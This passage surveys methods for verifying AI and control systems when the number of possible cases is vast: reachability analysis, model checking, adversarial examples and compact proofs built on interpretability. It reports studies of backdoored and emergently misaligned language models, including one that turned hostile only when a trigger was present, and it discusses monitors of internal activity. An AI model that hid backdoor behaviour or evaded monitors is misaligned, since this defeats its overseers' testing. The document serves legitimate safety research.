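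Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so if it is 30 metres away, it has not crashed yet but no controller can prevent a crash. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds all such states. For each state on a grid, it computes how close the system will come to danger if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances, such as wind or another driver, are as bad as they can be. It works backwards in time, as the truck calculation worked backwards from the last town. A controller that keeps the system out of states from which danger is unavoidable is safe against every disturbance in the model, up to the error of the grid.

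The car has two variables, distance and speed. A drone usually needs 12, for its position, its orientation and their rates of change, and a grid with 100 values for each variable would have 10^24 points. In practice the method is limited to about five or six variables. The calculation is meant to prove safety, but it is subject to the curse in the form Bellman originally described.

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2020, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns the value. Training adjusts the network at randomly chosen states until its values nearly satisfy the equation that links each state to its neighbours. Like Bellman's polynomials, the network stores a formula instead of a table. Bansal and Tomlin applied it to a nine-variable problem in which three vehicles must avoid one another and a ten-variable problem in which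 two cars meet in a narrow passage.

They gave up the proof. On a grid, mathematicians can show that the error shrinks as the spacing gets finer, but a trained network can be wrong in places its training did not sample, and it may label an unsafe state as safe. In 2023 Albert Lin and Bansal recovered a weaker guarantee. They simulated the system from random states that the network labelled safe and tightened the threshold for "safe" until the sampled failures fell outside it. They could then say with high confidence that at most a small fraction of the remaining states were unsafe, which is a statistical bound of the same kind as 3/n. In 2025 Prashant Solanki and colleagues used a logic solver to bound the network's error over the whole region. This restores a full proof but requires solving a network verification problem, with the worst-case difficulty described above.

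### Proofs about software

Engineers who verify chips and programs ran into the same exponential growth decades ago and called it the state explosion problem. A circuit with 100 one-bit memory cells has 2^100 possible states, and early verification tools listed the reachable states one at a time. In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues described symbolic model checking, which handled systems with 10^20 states.

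Their method stores a set of states as a formula. For the circuit with 100 cells, the formula "the first cell is 0" stands for 2^99 states. The verifier uses the formula for the current states to compute one formula for all the states the circuit could be in one step later. It adds those states to the set and repeats until no new ones appear. If the final set contains no forbidden state, the circuit is safe. The amount of computation depends on the length of the formulas, which can be short for regular circuits, but Randal Bryant proved that the type of formula used here, the binary decision diagram, becomes exponentially long for multiplication.

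A much larger demonstration came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The researchers turned those tests into specifications and proved them for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs below 64 megabytes and rule out crashes, memory errors and similar failures. They apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't cover faults in a real chip.

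The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, while the number of 100-token prompts for a language model, 10^500, has 501. These proofs could not exist if premise 4 were true.

A formal proof can cover every case without checking each one because it can follow the program's structure. Suppose a loop copies a file into memory one byte at a time. The prover shows that the position starts within the allotted space, and that if it is within the space before a pass, it is still within it afterward. Those two steps cover a file of any length the specification allows. The prover can then rely on this result wherever the program uses the loop, without proving it again. A thousand such parts need roughly a thousand proofs, even though the number of combinations of their states multiplies with each part.

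The proofs are still long, totaling 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a program of 18,000 machine instructions whose proof has about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because a separate program, the Rocq prover, checks every step. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed.

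A large neural network also runs on ordinary code, and similar methods could prove that this code never crashes. Such a proof would not show whether the network's answers are safe, because the answers depend on the weights. The weights are not divided into parts with known guarantees, since a unit typically receives signals from every unit in the layer before it and no programmer decided what it should do. Unless researchers can work out what groups of units compute, a verifier has to track all the units together, and its bounds get looser with every layer.

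### The missing specification

The libraries also had the advantage that "the program does not crash" means the same thing for every input. Good behaviour by an AI system is seldom so easy to define. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) start from the three things a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. They describe five obstacles for AI: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling a system that learns, making the computations fast enough, and designing a system to be correct from the start. They discuss the dimension of the state space under the fourth, as one of several things that make computation slow.

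A missing specification is a separate problem from high dimension. A network that reads black-and-white pictures of four by four pixels and reports whether each shows the digit 7 has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a tester could run them all in a moment. But many of the pictures are smudges that people would disagree about, and until someone decides which ones count as a 7, the tester cannot say whether the network is right. The software libraries, by contrast, have an astronomical number of inputs but a specification that fits in a sentence.

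Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead of the network inside it. Nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like, but engineers can easily require that a car keep a minimum distance from every object. The same approach can work for some AI agents. If an agent can pay an invoice only through a program that requires a manager's signature, engineers can prove that no unsigned payment goes out, whatever the language model does. The proof covers only a small piece of ordinary code, so the size of the model does not affect it.

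A formal proof moves part of the difficulty into the model of the environment. A proof that a car keeps its distance has to assume something about other drivers, and Seshia and colleagues warn that it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic. If the model allows for every conceivable behaviour, the verifier reports many failures that would never happen. Seshia and colleagues propose looking for assumptions that the car can check as it drives, such as a limit on how hard the car ahead brakes. The guarantee then holds as long as the assumptions do, and the car can detect when one fails.

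Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI takes over the work of proving, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. People can write these down for a payment system. But when a chatbot gives medical advice, people care about whether the answer will harm the person who reads it, and nobody can yet state that property precisely enough to prove it, even for prompts of seven tokens.

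## Whether structure in what networks learn reduces the number of cases

Premise 3 is that a result in one case gives no information about the untested ones. This is true for an arbitrary system. Suppose a system has four possible inputs and is either right or wrong on each, which makes 16 possible patterns. After it passes tests on three inputs, two patterns remain, one in which it is right on the fourth input and one in which it is wrong. If all 16 patterns were equally likely before testing, the chance of a failure on the fourth input is still one in two.

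If real tasks were like this, machine learning would fail as well, because it too has to generalise from a sample of inputs. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, each with 3,072 colour values. A network trained on 50,000 of them can label more than 95% of new ones correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The photographs and their labels must therefore be related in a way that training can pick up. How much this helps a tester depends on what the relation is and whether the tester knows it.

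### Smoothness and dimension

The function a network learns may be smooth, and smoothness reduces the samples needed to estimate a function much as it does for a probability density. Charles Stone worked out the rate in 1982. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) states his result for functions of d variables with smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives that stay within a fixed bound. On the hardest function of this kind, the best possible method has a mean squared error of about m^(−2s/(2s+d)) after m samples. Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes about 100^((2s+d)/(2s)) samples, ignoring constants.

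| Variables | s = 1 | s = 5 | s = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 10^3074 | 10^616 | 10^207 |
| 30 | 10^32 | 10^8 | 10^4 |

Cutting the variables from 3,072 to 30 removes more than 3,000 zeros from the sample count in the first column, but 10^32 samples are still far more than anyone could collect. The count becomes manageable only if the function is also very smooth.

The table does not predict how many photographs a network needs, because Stone's rate describes the error in estimating numerical values of the hardest function in the class, while a classifier only has to pick the right category. But the assumption of one bounded derivative in 3,072 variables cannot explain why 50,000 examples are enough.

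Photographs seem to have far fewer than 3,072 degrees of freedom. The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables along which the data vary, and researchers can estimate it from the distances between neighbouring images. In d dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball around a point multiplies the number of data points inside it by about 2^d. In 2021, Phillip Pope and colleagues used an estimator based on this idea and found an intrinsic dimension of roughly 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 colour values at the usual size. These estimates are rough and probably too low, because even a million images are thinly spread in 40 dimensions.

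In *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018) reach a similar conclusion by argument rather than measurement. Approximating an arbitrary Lipschitz function of about 195,000 variables would take a "super-astronomical" number of examples, but networks learn to classify images of that size from a few million. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti infer that the data must lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.

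### Functions made of simple parts

Bellman, Kalaba and Kotkin had relied on smoothness to replace a table with a polynomial. Tomaso Poggio and colleagues (2017) studied functions built from simpler ones. Suppose a function of eight variables combines them in pairs, then combines the four results in pairs, and then combines the last two, so that it consists of seven functions of two variables each. If the functions have one bounded derivative, a network with a single hidden layer may need on the order of (1/e)^8 units to approximate a general function of eight variables to within an error e. A deep network whose layers follow the pairing needs about 7(1/e)^2 units to approximate the paired function. For an error of 0.1, that is 700 units instead of 100 million. With 1,024 variables, it is about 100,000 instead of 10^1024.

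This result shows that a small enough network exists, but training may fail to find it. Suppose there are 100 on-off switches, and a function reports whether an even number of the switches in some unknown subset are on. A deep network can compute this function with fewer than 100 two-input parts. But Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient-based training fails on such functions in practice, because the gradient carries almost no information about which switches belong to the subset.

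A tester who knows that the function has this form can find the subset by turning on one switch at a time. Those 100 tests, plus one with every switch off as a check, settle all 2^100 cases. A tester who doesn't know the form learns only the outputs for the 101 cases tested. Premise 3 can therefore be false of a system and still describe the situation of people who test it without knowing its structure.

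### Counting conversations and counting weights

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) argue that there are too many possible situations for anyone to achieve human-like intelligence by learning from data with a feasible amount of computation. They estimate that about 10^270 situations can arise in a 15-minute conversation. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, replies that behaviours resemble one another and that training does not search at random. Van Rooij and colleagues' reasoning would also imply that a phone's autocorrect could not work, since it cannot check every possible text either.

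Gyges is not quite fair in treating van Rooij and colleagues' whole case as a counting argument, because they also give a formal proof. It reduces a problem known to be hard to the problem of learning human-like behaviour. Michael Guerzhoy (2024) objected that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed, which is a more precise version of Gyges's point. A learner that must cope with any possible distribution faces a hopeless task, but human conversation is a single, highly regular distribution.

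Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, counts grid points in the parameter space. Even with two values per weight, a grid over a million weights has 2^1,000,000 points. Yao also argues that safe networks have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space, and concludes, "We cannot find the safe set".

Training follows the slope of the error instead of trying settings blindly, so it does not have to search the whole grid. Suppose the error is the sum of the squared distances between a million weights and their target values. The target is a single point with no volume, but the slope of the error leads straight to it, and one step of the right length reaches it. Training a real network is much messier. It also moves the weights towards whatever reduces the error, which may not be what is safe, but this problem would be just as serious with ten weights.

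The proof that safe networks have measure zero also has a gap. Yao calls a network safe if its safety margin is at least ε, and states that the margin changes continuously with the weights. A network with a margin of 2ε must then stay above ε under every sufficiently small change, so it sits inside a small ball of safe networks, which has nonzero volume. Yao argues that some change to the weights will always push the margin below ε. But the proof requires that change to be arbitrarily small, which is impossible for a network well above ε.

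Yao's own experiment also suggests that the set of safe policies does not have measure zero. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1%. If the set had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none. At the observed rate, blind sampling would find one in about 270 tries. The share might be far smaller for large networks or stricter thresholds, so safe networks could still be rare.

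Yao expects the objection that this is worst-case analysis. Yao replies that a highly capable system is a powerful optimizer, and if its objectives are misaligned it will seek out the edge cases that testers missed, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". That possibility, like the existence of attackers, is a good reason to distrust an average failure rate. But it does not support the grid count, because Yao assumes a system that already has bad objectives, and the count was supposed to show that training cannot avoid producing one.

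### Failures close to correct answers

A network that generalizes well on average can still fail on inputs nearly identical to ones it handles correctly. In *Can We Rely on AI?*, Higham (2023) altered a photograph of a golden retriever too slightly for a person to notice. A network trained on over a million images labelled the original correctly but labelled the altered version a cabbage butterfly. Inputs altered slightly to cause errors are called adversarial examples.

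Bortolussi and Sanguinetti argue that the low dimension of the data, which makes learning possible, also makes networks vulnerable in this way. Training fixes how a network responds along the directions in which the data vary, but leaves its response in all other directions more or less accidental.

Suppose a linear classifier is trained on images in which the first variable is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and 10,000 other variables are always zero. The classifier multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image a dog if the total is positive. Training sets the first weight to 1. The other weights keep their random starting values of +0.01 or −0.01, because their variables are always zero. The classifier is right on every real image. But an attacker who knows the weights can shift each of the 10,000 variables by 0.011 in whichever direction lowers a dog's total.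 Together the shifts lower it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.011 = 1.1, from 1 to −0.1, so the classifier labels the dog a cat. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and change the total by about 0.011, so testing with random noise would practically never reveal the problem.

Penalising large weights during training would remove the leftover weights in this example. Deep networks have proved harder to repair. The usual defence is to train them on adversarial examples, but in 2024 the best networks for CIFAR-10 still failed on about a quarter of the images when an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 8/255.

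Higham also surveys theorems showing that adversarial examples are inevitable, and stresses that each depends on assumptions about the data and the classifier. For example, Ali Shafahi and colleagues (2019) treat images as points in a cube of side 1 and consider a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. If the images of that class are spread evenly over the cube, more than 99.99% of them are either misclassified or within a distance of 2 of a point that the classifier assigns to another class. That distance is small in 3,072 dimensions, where two random points in the cube are about 23 apart.

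Real images are not spread evenly. If the images of a class used only half the range of each colour value, they would be at least 2^3072 times as dense, and the theorem would guarantee an adversarial example only within a distance of about 26. Two random points are typically closer than that, so the guarantee would be useless. Higham therefore suggests estimating the intrinsic dimension of the inputs and reducing it if necessary. This fits Bortolussi and Sanguinetti's account if the reduction applies to what the network receives, because an attacker then has fewer unused directions to exploit. They warn that even this may fail against an attacker who knows the whole system.

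### Behaviour that changes together

Training a language model to change one behaviour can also change others that seem unrelated. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class, so the code alone had not caused it.

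This is evidence against premise 3, since behaviour in one area gave information about behaviour in others. But the researchers had not intended the connection, and a tester who assumed that a model's coding habits are unrelated to its other advice would have missed it. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced much of the effect to a single pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters in text. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect.

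Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. It gave hostile answers to other questions almost only when the prompt included the trigger, so ordinary tests would have found nothing wrong. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Premise 3 therefore holds in practice for backdoors of this kind.

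### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

If researchers can work out what a network has learned, they can use the explanation to shorten a proof about its performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it carries out. The researchers trained 151 transformers from different random starts to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all and compare the results with the proofs.

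The networks had one layer with a single attention head, the component that sets how much each number in the input contributes to the output. The head gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copied what it attended to, so the largest number dominated the output. The order of the numbers and a separate path that bypasses the head made almost no difference.

Because the head takes a weighted average, many inputs need no separate check. In the input 50, 10, 30, 20, the largest number is 50, and the last number has a special role because the network answers from that position. Apart from small effects of order, the margin of 50 over any wrong answer has the same sign as a sum with one term for each number in the input. This sum is exactly halfway between the sums for 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20, so if the network is right on both of those inputs, it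 must also be right on 50, 10, 30, 20. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers, using the worst order for each.

Gross and colleagues went on to shorten the proof further. They treated all numbers well below the largest as a group and assumed the worst about each group, and they replaced some of the network's matrices with simpler approximations. In all they compared 102 ways of building a proof, including these:

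| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next reduces the work by only a further factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. Some of the other short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of practically zero, although the networks were almost always right.

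The saving grows with the length of the input. According to Gross and colleagues' formulas, each extra number multiplies the work of running every input by more than 64. For these networks, the second method avoids this exponential growth by using knowledge of the algorithm, and its work grows only with the square of the length. With inputs of 20 numbers, there are about 10^36 cases to run, but the second method takes only about 25 times as much work as it does for inputs of four numbers.

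The guarantee gets weaker because an explanation never fits the weights exactly. The remainder looks like noise, and a proof must assume that the noise in different parts of the network combines in the most harmful way possible. When the researchers simplified three of the matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. This difficulty arose with only one layer, and large language models have dozens. The researchers suggest that heuristic estimates of the typical error might have to replace worst-case bounds, which would mean giving up a strict proof.

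*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound with less computation. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs on networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The task has only 14,400 inputs, so the study applied compact proofs to a different kind of algorithm but not to a larger set of cases.

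Researchers disagree about how far anyone can explain much larger networks. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion study from the same company, Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons are sparsely active and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. If this holds up, it would make explanations much easier to find, but it would not by itself give a proof. A description that is right about a neuron most of the time still leaves errors, and a proof has to assume that those errors add up.

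Two leading laboratories have moved away from seeking complete explanations of how models work. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand fully the mechanisms inside neural networks. The team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour that has already occurred and a concern that reading a model's written reasoning will catch less misbehaviour as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A monitor has to deal only with the inputs that arrive, though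 it must recognise a failure when one occurs.
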